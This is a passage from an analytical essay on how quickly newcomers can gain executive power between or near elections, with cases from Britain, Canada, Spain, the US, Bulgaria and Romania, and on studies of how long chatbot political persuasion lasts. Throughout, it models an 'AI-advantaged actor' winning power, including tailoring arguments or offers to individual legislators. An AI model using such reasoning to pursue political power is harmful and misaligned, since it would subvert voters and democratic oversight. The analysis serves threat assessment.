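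Welp and Whitehead are more cautious. They think recall could serve as a "safety valve" where the alternative might be a coup or violent protest, but they conclude that Latin America's experience so far shows the dangers of recall more clearly than its benefits.

Most past recall campaigns failed because they gathered too few signatures or lost the vote. An actor that could use much better AI to win over most voters would have neither problem, so those failures are limited evidence about what it could do. In California, the 102-day minimum would still give voters time to reconsider, and Proposition 5 would keep a newcomer from immediately replacing the governor. Taiwan has less protection after a legislator's first year. A recall vote can take place as little as 20 days after certification, and removing a dozen legislators could change control of the chamber before any by-election filled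 their seats.

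## Changing leaders between general elections

Britain changed its prime minister six times between July 2016 and July 2026. A general election caused only one of those changes, in 2024; in the other five, the governing party replaced its own leader. Legislators, party members and sometimes a single official can lawfully hand over a country's highest offices between general elections, often within weeks.

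### How Andy Burnham became prime minister

At the start of 2026 Andy Burnham was mayor of Greater Manchester and Labour's most popular politician in the polls. He could not challenge Keir Starmer for the party leadership because Labour accepts only MPs as candidates. When a seat fell vacant in nearby Gorton and Denton, Burnham asked the party's National Executive Committee (NEC) for permission to stand, which any mayor needs. The committee refused by eight votes to one, with the chair abstaining, and Burnham had no right of appeal (LabourList, *Andy Burnham blocked from standing in by-election by Labour NEC committee*, 2026). Starmer voted with the majority. The party said it wanted to avoid the cost of a second campaign to replace Burnham as mayor. The decision backfired when the Greens won the seat in February (Matthijs and Harris, *Andy Burnham*, 2026).

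Labour then did very badly in the local elections of 7 May, and close to 100 of its MPs called on Starmer to resign or say when he would. On 14 May Josh Simons, the MP for Makerfield, gave up his seat so that Burnham could run for it. This time the NEC let Burnham stand, and no one else made the shortlist (LabourList's *Andy Burnham confirmed as Labour’s Makerfield candidate* (2026)). The seat was risky because Simons had won it by only about 5,400 votes in 2024 and Reform UK had just won nearly every council seat there. On 18 June Burnham took 24,927 votes, or 54.8 per cent, in a constituency with an electorate of 77,462 (UK Parliament's *By-election for the constituency of Makerfield on 18 June 2026* (2026)). No members of the public outside Makerfield voted at any stage of his rise to prime minister.

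Starmer could have stayed on and contested a leadership election. A challenger to a Labour leader needs nominations from a fifth of the party's MPs, which at the time meant 81 of 403, and the sitting leader is on the ballot automatically. Newsday's *How Burnham's resounding victory could lead to Starmer's downfall* (2026) reported that Starmer insisted the day after the by-election that he would run. Three days later, on 22 June, he resigned as leader, saying he had heard "the answer of my parliamentary party", although his MPs had held no formal vote (The Star's *Prime Minister Keir Starmer's resignation speech in full* (2026)).

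Nominations for a successor opened on 9 July, and 322 Labour MPs backed Burnham on the first day. A rival would have needed nominations from all 81 others. Burnham finished with 379 nominations, according to the Institute for Government's *How do Labour Party leadership contests work?*. Labour declared him leader on 17 July without a ballot of its members. The King appointed him prime minister on 20 July, 32 days after the by-election and 67 days after Simons gave up the seat.

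### Party members and party rules

If a second candidate had reached 81 nominations and won enough support from trade unions or local parties, Labour's members and affiliated supporters would have chosen between the two in August. The party would have announced the result on 29 August, six weeks later than it actually did. About 161,000 people voted in Labour's 2025 deputy leadership contest.

An outsider might try to win such a contest by recruiting new members. Labour limits this by requiring voters to have joined months earlier. Only people who had joined by 25 December 2025 could have voted in the summer of 2026, according to the Labour Party's *Labour Leadership 2026* (2026). The party was more open in 2015, when 105,000 people paid £3 each to vote as "registered supporters", a category that Labour abolished in 2021.

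Labour's members can also save a leader whom the MPs reject. Jeremy Corbyn lost a confidence vote among Labour MPs in 2016, refused to resign and won the leadership contest that followed. Conservative MPs can remove their leader in a confidence vote without the members having a say (Left Foot Forward, 2025). An actor that had won over most of a party's MPs could therefore remove a Conservative prime minister more reliably than a Labour one.

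Parties can change these rules without legislation. According to the House of Commons Library, a committee of backbench MPs sets the rules for the first stage of Conservative contests. In October 2022, when the party wanted to replace Liz Truss quickly, candidates needed 100 nominations. Rishi Sunak was the only candidate formally nominated, and he became prime minister five days after Truss announced her resignation. In 2024, when the party was in opposition and in less of a hurry, candidates needed only ten.

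### Mark Carney and prime ministers without a seat

Mark Carney became Canada's prime minister in 2025 without having held elected office. Justin Trudeau announced on 6 January that he would step down once the Liberal Party had chosen a new leader. Carney won 86 per cent of the roughly 152,000 votes in the party's contest and took office on 14 March, 67 days after Trudeau's announcement. Burnham needed the same number of days from Simons's resignation.

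The Liberals' contest was much easier to vote in than Labour's. Any citizen or permanent resident aged 14 or over could register for free until 27 January, three weeks after Trudeau's announcement. A campaign that could recruit 80,000 voters in those three weeks might have chosen the prime minister of a country of about 41 million people. Candidates, however, each had to pay the party 350,000 Canadian dollars to enter.

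Carney had no seat in parliament. He called a general election instead of waiting for a by-election, and he and his party won on 28 April. Luo (2026), in *Andy Burnham and the Constitution*, lists several other prime ministers who began without a seat in the lower house. In Britain, Alec Douglas-Home was a member of the House of Lords when he became prime minister in October 1963. He gave up his place there and won a seat in the Commons 19 days after his appointment. Luo concludes that the British constitution allows someone outside the Commons to become prime minister as long as they will soon become an MP.

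Mark Elliott, a professor of public law at Cambridge, argues in *Does the Prime Minister have to be an MP?* (Public Law for Everyone, 2026) that prime ministers must sit in the Commons because their position depends on its confidence. Luo replies that someone outside the Commons can also have its confidence, and that another minister can answer MPs' questions for a few weeks. If Luo is right, Burnham needed to win Makerfield only because of a Labour rule, which the party could change.

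Taking office before winning a seat is risky. Patrick Gordon Walker became British foreign secretary in October 1964 after losing his seat. A colleague gave up a safe seat for him, but he lost the by-election and had to resign in January 1965.

### Spain's constructive vote of no confidence

Burnham and Carney each took over a party that was already in power. In 2018, Spain's government passed to a different party, also without a general election. The Spanish constitution allows this through a constructive vote of no confidence, in which legislators can dismiss a prime minister only by electing a named successor in the same vote.

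West Germany introduced the constructive vote of no confidence in 1949. Under ordinary rules, parties that agree on nothing else can combine to bring down a government, as the left and the far right did in France in December 2024. A constructive vote also requires them to agree on a replacement. This protects a government from opponents who cannot do so, but when they can, the handover takes only days.

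In Spain, 35 members of the lower house can propose a motion to replace the prime minister. The house must wait at least five days before voting, and the motion needs 176 of the 350 votes. The prime minister cannot dissolve parliament while the motion is pending. The Socialist Party filed its motion on 25 May 2018, the day after a court ruling in a corruption case that damaged Prime Minister Mariano Rajoy's party. On 1 June the house voted by 180 to 169 to replace Rajoy with the Socialist leader, Pedro Sánchez, who took office the next day. The process took eight days, and the next general election was not due for another two years.

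Sánchez was not a member of parliament either, but he led its second-largest party. Spanish legislators brought six such motions between 1980 and 2023, and only his succeeded. In 2023 the far-right party Vox proposed Ramón Tamames, an 89-year-old economist who belonged to no party. He received 53 votes, 52 of them from Vox members.

### Vacancies and defections in the United States

American presidents serve fixed terms, but the presidency can change hands between elections. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, the president nominates a replacement when the vice-presidency falls vacant, and both houses of Congress must approve the nominee by majority vote. After Vice-President Spiro Agnew resigned on 10 October 1973 while under investigation for corruption, Richard Nixon nominated Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House. The Senate approved Ford by 92 votes to 3 and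 the House by 387 to 35, and he took office on 6 December. When Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974, Ford became president, although he had been elected to public office only by the voters of one congressional district in Michigan.

Ford then nominated Nelson Rockefeller as vice-president, and after Congress approved him, the country had a president and a vice-president who had not won a national election. When the vice-presidency is vacant, the Speaker of the House is next in line. In the autumn of 1973 the Speaker was Carl Albert, a Democrat, so if Nixon had left office before Congress approved Ford, the presidency would have passed to the other party.

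Another part of the amendment lets even fewer people, as few as nine, transfer the president's powers. If the vice-president and at least eight of the 15 heads of executive departments declare the president unable to serve, the vice-president takes over at once. If the president disputes the declaration, the vice-president keeps the powers only if two-thirds of each house agree within about three weeks. No vice-president has taken over this way.

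When a US senator dies or resigns, the governor in most states appoints a temporary replacement. After J.D. Vance left the Senate in January 2025 to become vice-president, Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, appointed his lieutenant governor, Jon Husted. Husted was in office within two weeks, but Ohio's voters had no say over the seat until November 2026.

Members of Congress can also change party without facing a new election. The Senate that met in January 2001 had 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats, and the Republicans controlled it through the vice-president's tie-breaking vote. On 24 May Jim Jeffords of Vermont, whom voters had re-elected as a Republican six months earlier, announced that he would leave the party and sit with the Democrats. When the change took effect on 6 June, the Democrats gained the majority and every committee chair, and they kept them until after the November 2002 elections.

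One defection can change which party controls a chamber only when the chamber is almost evenly split. In the Senate that meets in January 2027, six Democrats would have to switch parties before the Republican vice-president's vote could decide control. In the House, at least 41 Democrats would have to switch for control to change.

### Persuading hundreds of people

| Change | Whose support decided it | Days | Position beforehand |
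|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham, 2026 | 379 Labour MPs (81 needed to enter) | 67, from Simons's resignation | Mayor and former cabinet minister |
| Carney, 2025 | About 152,000 Liberal voters | 67, from Trudeau's announcement | Former head of two central banks |
| Sánchez, 2018 | 180 deputies (176 needed) | 8, from the motion | Leader of the second-largest party |
| Ford, 1973–74 | 479 members of Congress, then Nixon's resignation | 303, from Agnew's resignation | Republican leader in the House |
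| Democratic Senate majority, 2001 | One senator | 13, from Jeffords's announcement | Party with half the seats |

All of these changes except Ford's took between one and ten weeks, compared with the 23 months a newcomer in Britain would wait on average for a general election. But the table doesn't count the years each person had already spent earning the trust of a party or of people close to it. Burnham entered Parliament in 2001, served in the cabinet from 2007 to 2010 and ran twice for the Labour leadership before becoming mayor. Even Carney, the closest to an outsider, had run the central banks of Canada and Britain and was leading the Liberals' economic task force before the vacancy arose.

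An AI-advantaged actor without such a history would do better to win over someone with one. It could then tailor its arguments or offers to each of a few hundred legislators, whose records and interests are public. Legislators may be harder to persuade than ordinary voters, since they often know the candidates personally and hear from their rivals every day, but very few may need to change their minds. In 1972 the West German opposition tried to replace Chancellor Willy Brandt through a constructive vote of no confidence and fell two votes short. Markus Wolf, who had run East Germany's foreign intelligence service, later said that the service had paid one deputy 50,000 marks to help keep Brandt in office.

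Public opinion can also do much to persuade MPs to change their leader. Labour's MPs turned to Burnham after heavy election losses, and his win in Makerfield suggested that he might save their seats. An actor that made one of a governing party's senior figures very popular might not have to lobby the MPs. Popularity does not bring an opposition party to power in the same way. Reform's long lead in the polls helped to bring Starmer down, but another Labour politician replaced him.

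### Refusals, vacancies and borrowed mandates

Labour's National Executive Committee (NEC) refused to let Burnham stand in January 2026, which kept him out of Parliament for nearly five months. A party committee can block a popular candidate without voters' support, but only while the party's MPs and members tolerate the decision. Starmer's allies still dominated the NEC in May, but by then the pressure on Labour's officials was too strong for them to refuse again.

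A candidate who needs a seat also depends on an MP leaving one. According to the Institute for Government's *By-elections since the 2024 general election*, only seven British by-elections took place between the general election of July 2024 and October 2026, about one every four months across 650 constituencies. Simons resigned and opened a seat for Burnham, but few MPs would do this for someone they did not know.

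A leader who takes office between elections also has to govern with the parliament that voters have already elected. Sánchez's party still had only 84 of the 350 seats after he took office. The lower house rejected his budget in February 2019, and he had to call an election.

Burnham inherited a large majority but had a weaker claim to it than his predecessors. Craig argues that British voters now choose a team of leaders and a manifesto as well as a local MP (*Uncomfortable, But Not Unconstitutional*, 2026). Earlier prime ministers who took over between elections, such as Theresa May and Rishi Sunak, had belonged to their party's winning team. Burnham was not even an MP in 2024, which may be why he took care to endorse Labour's manifesto from that election. By convention, the House of Lords gives extra weight to manifesto promises, but a new leader with a very different programme could not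 rely on this.

In *Does Andy Burnham have a mandate?*, Haddon distinguishes the right to be prime minister, which comes from the confidence of MPs, from the political support needed to stay in office. Burnham clearly had the right, but his political support was less certain. In a poll that Matthijs and Harris cite, only 27 per cent of Britons thought he should become prime minister without a contest. Haddon suggests that MPs should vote to confirm each new prime minister, as the Scottish and Welsh parliaments do for their first ministers. This would put each MP's choice on record, though it would hardly have delayed Burnham.

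An inherited mandate restricts new laws more than it restricts the use of powers the government already has. Haddon points out in *Labour leadership uncertainty highlights growing ignorance about the UK's constitution* that Britain has no acting prime ministers. A new prime minister therefore has the full powers of the office from the first day. Lawless (2026) reported in *UK's new prime minister gathers his Cabinet after sweeping away Starmer supporters* that Burnham had removed Starmer's allies from the government by the time his cabinet first met, on 21 July. Burnham can use the powers of the office until the next general election, which need not come before August 2029, unless Labour's MPs decide to replace him too.

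## How fast newcomers have won power when an election was near

Andy Burnham and Mark Carney became prime minister by taking over parties that already governed. Silvio Berlusconi and a few others instead built their own parties and, with an election near, took them into government within months.

The table shows the time from the day each newcomer publicly launched a party or candidacy to the day they took office. The wait as defined for W begins only once a newcomer has enough support to win, so the true waits were probably shorter.

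| Newcomer | Launch | Deciding vote | Took office | Launch to office | Electoral system | Resources at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silvio Berlusconi, Italy | 26 January 1994 | 27–28 March 1994 | 10 May 1994 | 104 days (3.4 months) | Three-quarters single-member seats, one-quarter proportional | Three national television channels, an advertising company, a large fortune |
| Simeon Saxe-Coburg-Gotha, Bulgaria | 6 April 2001 | 17 June 2001 | 24 July 2001 | 109 days (3.6 months) | Proportional, 4% threshold | Fame as the country's former child king |
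| Emmanuel Macron, France | 6 April 2016 | 7 May 2017 | 14 May 2017 | 403 days (13.2 months) | Two-round presidential vote | A post as economy minister, contacts among donors |
| Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine | 31 December 2018 | 21 April 2019 | 20 May 2019 | 140 days (4.6 months) | Two-round presidential vote | A hit television series in which he played the president |
| Rumen Radev, Bulgaria | 2 March 2026 | 19 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 67 days (2.2 months) | Proportional, 4% threshold | Nine years as president |

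*The Rise of Outsiders in Latin America, 1980–2010* (Carreras 2012) divides candidates who run with a new party into "full outsiders", who have no political career, and "mavericks", who have one. Berlusconi, Simeon and Zelensky were full outsiders. Macron and Radev were closer to mavericks, and voters already knew how they behaved in office.

### New parties in Italy and Bulgaria

Ten days after Italy's president dissolved parliament, Berlusconi announced in a televised speech that he was entering politics. Corruption investigations had wrecked the parties that had governed Italy for decades, and many of their voters were looking for an alternative. His party, Forza Italia, won the largest share of the proportional vote, 21 per cent. That would have left it far from power on its own, but Berlusconi had allied with the Northern League in the north and the National Alliance further south, and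 together they won 366 of the 630 seats in the lower house.

The 104 days leave out much of the preparation. Berlusconi's associates had set up the first Forza Italia association in June 1993, and managers from his advertising company had helped to find candidates. Counting from that June, he took more than ten months to win power. He also depended on his allies to keep it, and his government fell when the Northern League left the coalition in December 1994.

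Simeon became king of Bulgaria at the age of six and reigned until the monarchy ended in 1946. He wanted to run for president in 2001, but the Constitutional Court ruled that candidates must have lived in the country for the previous five years. He instead announced a movement to contest the June parliamentary election. It won almost 43 per cent of the vote and 120 of the 240 seats, one short of a majority, and he became prime minister in coalition with a party supported mainly by the Turkish minority.

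Simeon took office quickly because he launched his movement ten weeks before a scheduled election. A newcomer who became popular at a random moment in a four-year term would rarely have been so quick. With an entry deadline one month before the vote and Simeon's five-week handover, the chance of taking office within 3.6 months is (3.6 − 1 − 1.2) / 48, or about 3 per cent.

Radev had less need to plan around the calendar, because Bulgaria had held seven early elections since April 2021. The intervals between them ranged from 98 days to almost 18 months. The formula for uneven terms gives an average wait of about six months until the next election. If every parliament had lasted its full four years, the average wait would have been two years.

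Bulgaria's government resigned in December 2025 after large anti-corruption protests, and the last of these elections followed. Radev announced on 19 January that he would give up the presidency, and presented his coalition, Progressive Bulgaria, on 2 March. It won 43.9 per cent of the vote and 131 seats, which gave Bulgaria its first single-party majority since 1997. Counting from his January announcement instead, he took 109 days to become prime minister, exactly as long as Simeon.

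Radev's allies have since kept the presidency. His former vice-president, Iliana Iotova, automatically replaced him in January and had to stand for election in the autumn. The Sofia Globe's *Pro-Kremlin candidate Yotova wins Bulgarian presidential elections* (2026) reports that Progressive Bulgaria endorsed her. She won the runoff on 1 November with 57.6 per cent, on a turnout of only about 28 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Iotova wins Bulgarian presidential runoff* (2026). Eight months after Radev presented the coalition, its leader was prime minister, it had a majority in parliament, and its preferred candidate had won a five-year term as president.

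Both Bulgarian newcomers used existing parties to get onto the ballot. A court refused to register Simeon's movement in April 2001, so it ran under the registration of two tiny, little-known parties. Progressive Bulgaria was a coalition of three existing parties, and Radev founded a party of the same name only on 17 April 2026, two days before the vote. Like American filing deadlines, Bulgaria's registration rules did little to delay newcomers who could use an existing party's place on the ballot.

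### Presidents who soon won a parliament as well

Macron took the longest of the five, at 179 days from declaring his candidacy to his inauguration. He launched his movement, En Marche!, while still a minister in a Socialist government, resigned in August 2016 and declared his candidacy on 16 November. His chances improved greatly in January 2017, when a newspaper reported that the conservative favourite, François Fillon, had paid his wife from public funds for work she had apparently not done. Macron won 24 per cent in the first round and 66 per cent in the second, against Marine Le Pen.

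A French president needs a majority in the National Assembly to carry out most of a programme. France elects its Assembly shortly after its president when both serve full terms. This allowed Emmanuel Macron to win a majority on 18 June 2017, six weeks after he won the presidency. His party, which had existed for 14 months, took 308 of the 577 seats.

Zelensky announced his candidacy on television just before midnight on New Year's Eve 2018. His associates had registered a party named after his series, *Servant of the People*, earlier that year. He won 30 per cent of the vote in the first round and 73 per cent in the runoff. But his party had no seats in parliament, and the next parliamentary election was not due until late October.

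Zelensky dissolved parliament as soon as he took office. Ukraine's constitution forbids dissolution in the last six months of parliament's term, which were due to begin on 27 May, a week after his inauguration. One of the governing parties had left the coalition on 17 May and argued that the others had 30 days to form a new one, which would have delayed any dissolution past 27 May. Zelensky replied that no real coalition had existed for years. The Constitutional Court upheld the dissolution, and on 21 July his party won 254 seats, with 226 needed for a majority. The new parliament met on 29 August and approved his choice of prime minister the same day. Zelensky, a comedian with no political experience, had gone from candidate to president with a parliamentary majority in 241 days.

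Carreras's research on Latin America suggests that outsiders benefit when presidential and parliamentary elections are held on separate dates. When both are held on the same day, established parties have candidates campaigning in every district who also promote the party's presidential candidate. An outsider without such an organisation is at less of a disadvantage when only the presidency is being contested. Carreras found that compulsory voting and the rules on re-election also affect how well outsiders do.

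Macron and Zelensky also benefited from parliamentary elections held soon after they won the presidency, since their candidates could run on the new president's popularity. Javier Milei didn't have that opportunity because Argentina staggers its legislative elections.

### A party founded by an AI engineer

Takahiro Anno, a Japanese AI engineer and science-fiction writer, came fifth in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, where he campaigned with an AI avatar that answered thousands of voters' questions. On 8 May 2025 he founded Team Mirai ("Team Future"), which wants to use technology to involve citizens more directly in politics.

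Ten weeks later Team Mirai won one upper house seat, which Anno took. It received more than 2 per cent of the national vote, enough for legal status as a political party and a claim to public funding. When Sanae Takaichi called her early election in January 2026, the party was ready and won 11 of the 465 lower house seats. It now holds 12 of the 713 seats in the two houses and is not part of the government.

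That is a fast start for a party with about 2,600 members, but it left the party far from power. Team Mirai is weak evidence about what an AI advantage could achieve, because Anno's rivals could use similar tools and he proposed to make politics more participatory, not claiming a secret means of persuasion. But proportional seats in both houses let the party enter parliament with a few per cent of the vote, and the early election came only nine months after its founding.

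### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent with no party organisation, came first in the first round of Romania's presidential election. He had worked on sustainable development for the United Nations and had once been close to the far-right party AUR. He had barely registered in the polls earlier that autumn. One poll that ended two days before the vote put him at 8.1 per cent, and he won 22.9 per cent. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right mayor, joined him in the runoff after finishing 2,740 votes ahead of the Social Democratic prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu.

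The runoff was due on 8 December, and the sitting president's term was to end on 21 December. Georgescu could therefore have gone from little support in the polls to the presidency in about four weeks. He was not certain to win. His support in polls taken between the first round and the planned runoff ranged from 45 to 63 per cent, and Lasconi led in two of them.

#### What the authorities alleged

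The Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result on 2 December, after a recount. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence documents about Georgescu's online campaign. According to the documents, a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one supporter had paid TikTok users about $381,000 to promote Georgescu. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.

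On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the runoff, the court annulled the whole election. It held that breaches of election law had distorted voters' choice and given one candidate an unfair advantage. The breaches it listed included undeclared funding and the undisclosed use of digital technology and artificial intelligence.

#### What the evidence did and did not establish

The documents are fairly good evidence of a coordinated campaign whose funding broke the rules, but much weaker evidence of who directed it. Pew Research Center wrote at the time that "substantial Russian interference" had come to light, but the documents mostly pointed to similarities with Russian operations elsewhere. Responsibility became less clear later that month, when the investigative website Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, one of the governing parties, had paid for a TikTok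 campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general said that Russia had run a large disinformation campaign, and charged Georgescu with complicity in a plan for violent unrest after the annulment. Georgescu denies wrongdoing.

Nobody has established how many votes the online campaign changed. The jump from 8 to 23 per cent might mean that it persuaded people very quickly, but pollsters may also have missed supporters the candidate already had. The documents also don't show that AI made the difference, since paid influencers and coordinated accounts are older techniques. The recount found no sign that officials had miscounted the ballots.

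Lasconi, who might have become president two days later, condemned the annulment. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should not cancel an election on classified intelligence alone and should set out precisely what was wrong and how they know. That seems right, and Romania's court did not meet this standard because its judgment relied heavily on summaries outsiders could not check. People who distrusted the court therefore had little reason to change their minds, and tens of thousands of them protested over the following months.

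#### The rerun

The government set a new election for May 2025. Georgescu tried to stand again, but the Central Electoral Bureau rejected his candidacy on 9 March, and the Constitutional Court upheld the decision two days later. Both relied on the December ruling, reasoning that someone who had broken the rules of the earlier election could not be trusted to defend the constitution.

George Simion, the leader of AUR, promised to bring Georgescu into power and won 41 per cent in the first round on 4 May, more than the two men's combined share of less than 37 per cent in November. Even if a burst of online manipulation had produced Georgescu's support, his voters did not return to the older parties after five months of publicity about it.

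Simion lost the runoff on 18 May to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, by 46.4 per cent to 53.6. Dan had not run in November. He announced his campaign ten days after the annulment and took office 161 days later, on 26 May. The rerun gave opponents of the far right time to find a stronger candidate, and turnout in the runoff rose to almost 65 per cent.

Romania's calendar would have let the first-round leader take office within a month. Judges delayed the handover by about five months, from 21 December to 26 May, by cancelling the election while it was under way. A country that relied on the same remedy against a newcomer with better AI would need to find proof of wrongdoing within days, and there might be none if the persuasion was legal.

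### The newcomers who lost

The table lists only newcomers who won quickly and leaves out all those who had similar advantages and failed, so it makes newcomers look far more successful than they are.

Mario Monti, Italy's sitting prime minister and a respected economist, formed a new party for the February 2013 election, and his alliance won about a tenth of the vote. Eleven British MPs left the Labour and Conservative parties in early 2019 to form what became Change UK, and by the end of that year none was still in Parliament. Michael Bloomberg entered the Democratic presidential primaries in November 2019, spent about a billion dollars of his own money, and won only the territory of American Samoa.

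Studies that count losers as well as winners give a better sense of the odds. *New party parliamentary entry in Western Europe, 1960-2010* (Bolin, 2014) examined 238 elections in 18 countries. Only 175 new parties won their first seat in these elections, and in 54 per cent of the elections none did. *Contagion From Abroad* (van de Wardt, Pilet and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough idea of how many tried. It found 2,191 new parties standing in national elections in 17 Western European countries between 1961 and 2016.

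Dividing 175 by 2,191 suggests that about 8 per cent of new parties ever win a seat. The true figure could differ by several points, because the two studies cover slightly different countries and years, and van de Wardt and colleagues count mergers that Bolin excludes. The rate at a party's first election must be lower, since some parties enter parliament only at their second or third attempt.

*How Do Challenger Parties Gain Access to Government?*, by Hjorth, Larsen and Nyrup, covers parties without government experience in 19 Western European countries from 1950 to 2017. These parties rarely joined a government when they first entered parliament, but their chances roughly doubled after one term there.

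Parties that win seats may be stronger than those that don't, so Hjorth and colleagues also compared Danish parties that had just won a place on a local council with those that had just missed one. The parties that got in were nearly 20 percentage points more likely to join the local government after a later election. Their positions and language had moved towards the centre, which seems to have made them more acceptable as partners. Established parties gained no similar benefit. Where governments are coalitions, a new party may therefore have to wait a full term after its first success, unless it wins so many seats that others can hardly govern without it, as Simeon's did.

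Emanuele and Sikk, in *Party (System) Crashers?*, use a stricter definition, under which a genuinely new party has a new name and structure, does not succeed an earlier parliamentary party, and has no important former politicians among its leading members. They found only 125 such parties in more than 350 Western European elections after 1945. Macron's party would probably not qualify because he had been a minister.

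#### Newcomers in presidential elections

A presidential candidate can win office without first building a party that holds many seats in parliament, so outsiders ought to do better in presidential systems. Corrales (2008), in *Latin America's Neocaudillismo*, compared elections in 21 Latin American and 10 European countries between 1988 and 2006. He counted as newcomers only people who had never run for office or held a major public post. Newcomers won more than 10 per cent of the vote in 17 of the 87 Latin American elections (19.5 per cent), but in only three of the 46 European ones. They were more likely to emerge where the economy was unstable and many parties competed.

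Outright victories are rarer. *Outsider Presidents, Institutional Performance, and Governability in Latin America* (Carreras 2015) counts eight politically inexperienced candidates who won presidencies with new parties in 25 years. If elections were as frequent as in Corrales's data, the region held about 115 presidential elections in that time, and these candidates won roughly 7 per cent of them. Other definitions give higher totals. *For Latin Americans, Trump's Outsider Win Is a Familiar Story* (Americas Quarterly, published after the 2016 US election) counts 13 outsiders who had won since the mid-1980s and eight who had come second, three of whom later became president.

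Most of the newcomers counted in these rates never came close to having enough support, so the rates are little help in estimating how long a newcomer with majority support would have to wait. An actor whose AI could quickly win over most voters would have overcome the main obstacle that stopped the others, so the winners are a better guide to that actor's timetable. Without any AI advantage, Simeon and Radev were each leading a government less than four months after announcing their plans, and Zelensky became president less than five months after announcing his. All three were already famous, and each announced his plans when an election was due or almost unavoidable.

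## Whether persuasion lasts until voting day

The estimates of the wait assume that support lasts until the election. If voters return to their earlier views before then, an actor could win over most of them in spring and still lose in autumn. Support needs to last only until people vote, not through the transfer period that follows. A newcomer who becomes popular just before the filing deadline for the US House of Representatives has to stay popular for about eight months. Sanae Takaichi had to stay popular for only 20 days after she announced Japan's early election.

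### How researchers measure what is left

To measure persuasion, researchers randomly split volunteers into a treated group, who might talk with a chatbot that argues for a policy, and a control group, who don't. Both groups then rate how much they agree with the policy, often from 0 to 100. The effect is the difference between the two average ratings. The researchers ask both groups again weeks or months later to find out how much of the effect has faded.

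The control group matters at the follow-up because news can shift opinion in both groups after the conversation. Suppose the treated group averages 62 after the conversation and the control group 50, an effect of 12 points. A month later the treated group averages 59 and the control group 54. The treated group has dropped by only 3 points, but the effect has shrunk to 5 points, or 42 per cent of its original size.

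Some of the initial effect may never have been a real change of mind. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* notes that people may give the answer they think the researchers want and feel less pressure to do so later. Others may forget the information that persuaded them. Either way, measuring the effect within minutes of the message overstates how much would remain on voting day.

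Persuasion also faded quickly before AI. In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues studied television advertising in the 2000 presidential election and in subnational American elections in 2006. Most of the ads' effect soon disappeared, although some lasted at least six weeks in the presidential campaign.

### Two large experiments with chatbots

In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* each published a large study of persuasion by chatbots. In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in Britain. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and leading models of the time moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale.

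Conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinion 2.94 points, or 41 per cent, further than a written message did, which implies that the conversations had an initial effect of about 10 points. When the researchers went back to the same people a month later, they found that 36 to 42 per cent of that effect remained, or about 4 points.

The *Nature* study, by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested persuasion about candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that roughly a third of that increase remained a month later.

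How far chatbots moved voters depended heavily on the contest. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters only 1.51 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The largest shift came when 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

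Voters have usually heard a great deal about national candidates already, and many support their party's candidate out of loyalty. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, points out that the average effect of a whole American campaign is often zero. Voters may also rate a candidate more warmly without changing their vote. The American conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* in Science News. A little-known newcomer might be easier to promote than Harris or Trump, but the newcomer's reputation would also be easier for opponents to damage.

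### A longer follow-up and a field experiment

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the longest follow-up so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In September 2026 they contacted people who had discussed British policy issues with newer AI models or with human persuaders, in most cases ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of the human persuaders, who included champion debaters, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

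All these researchers paid people to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some users' views on universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally in a conversation.

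Those users' opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A single openly persuasive conversation with another group moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far. In a vote on the policy, these would be shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The chatbot with the hidden aim brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned.

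The effect was so small that the researchers dropped a planned survey of how long it lasted. In an earlier test, however, they had paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which took a favourable view of social media with half of them. Three weeks later, 60 per cent of the effect found in that test remained.

| Study | Subject | First effect | Time until follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
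| Velez and colleagues, earlier test | Social media | 0.168 standard deviations | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British policy issues | About 10 points | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | US presidential candidates | 2–3 points | 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policy issues | 12.9 points | Usually 10 months | 14% |

### What is left after one, six and twelve months

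Suppose a conversation moves opinion by 10 points and 40 per cent of the effect is left after a month. The simplest assumption is that the same share fades every month. After t months:

effect left = 10 × 0.4^t

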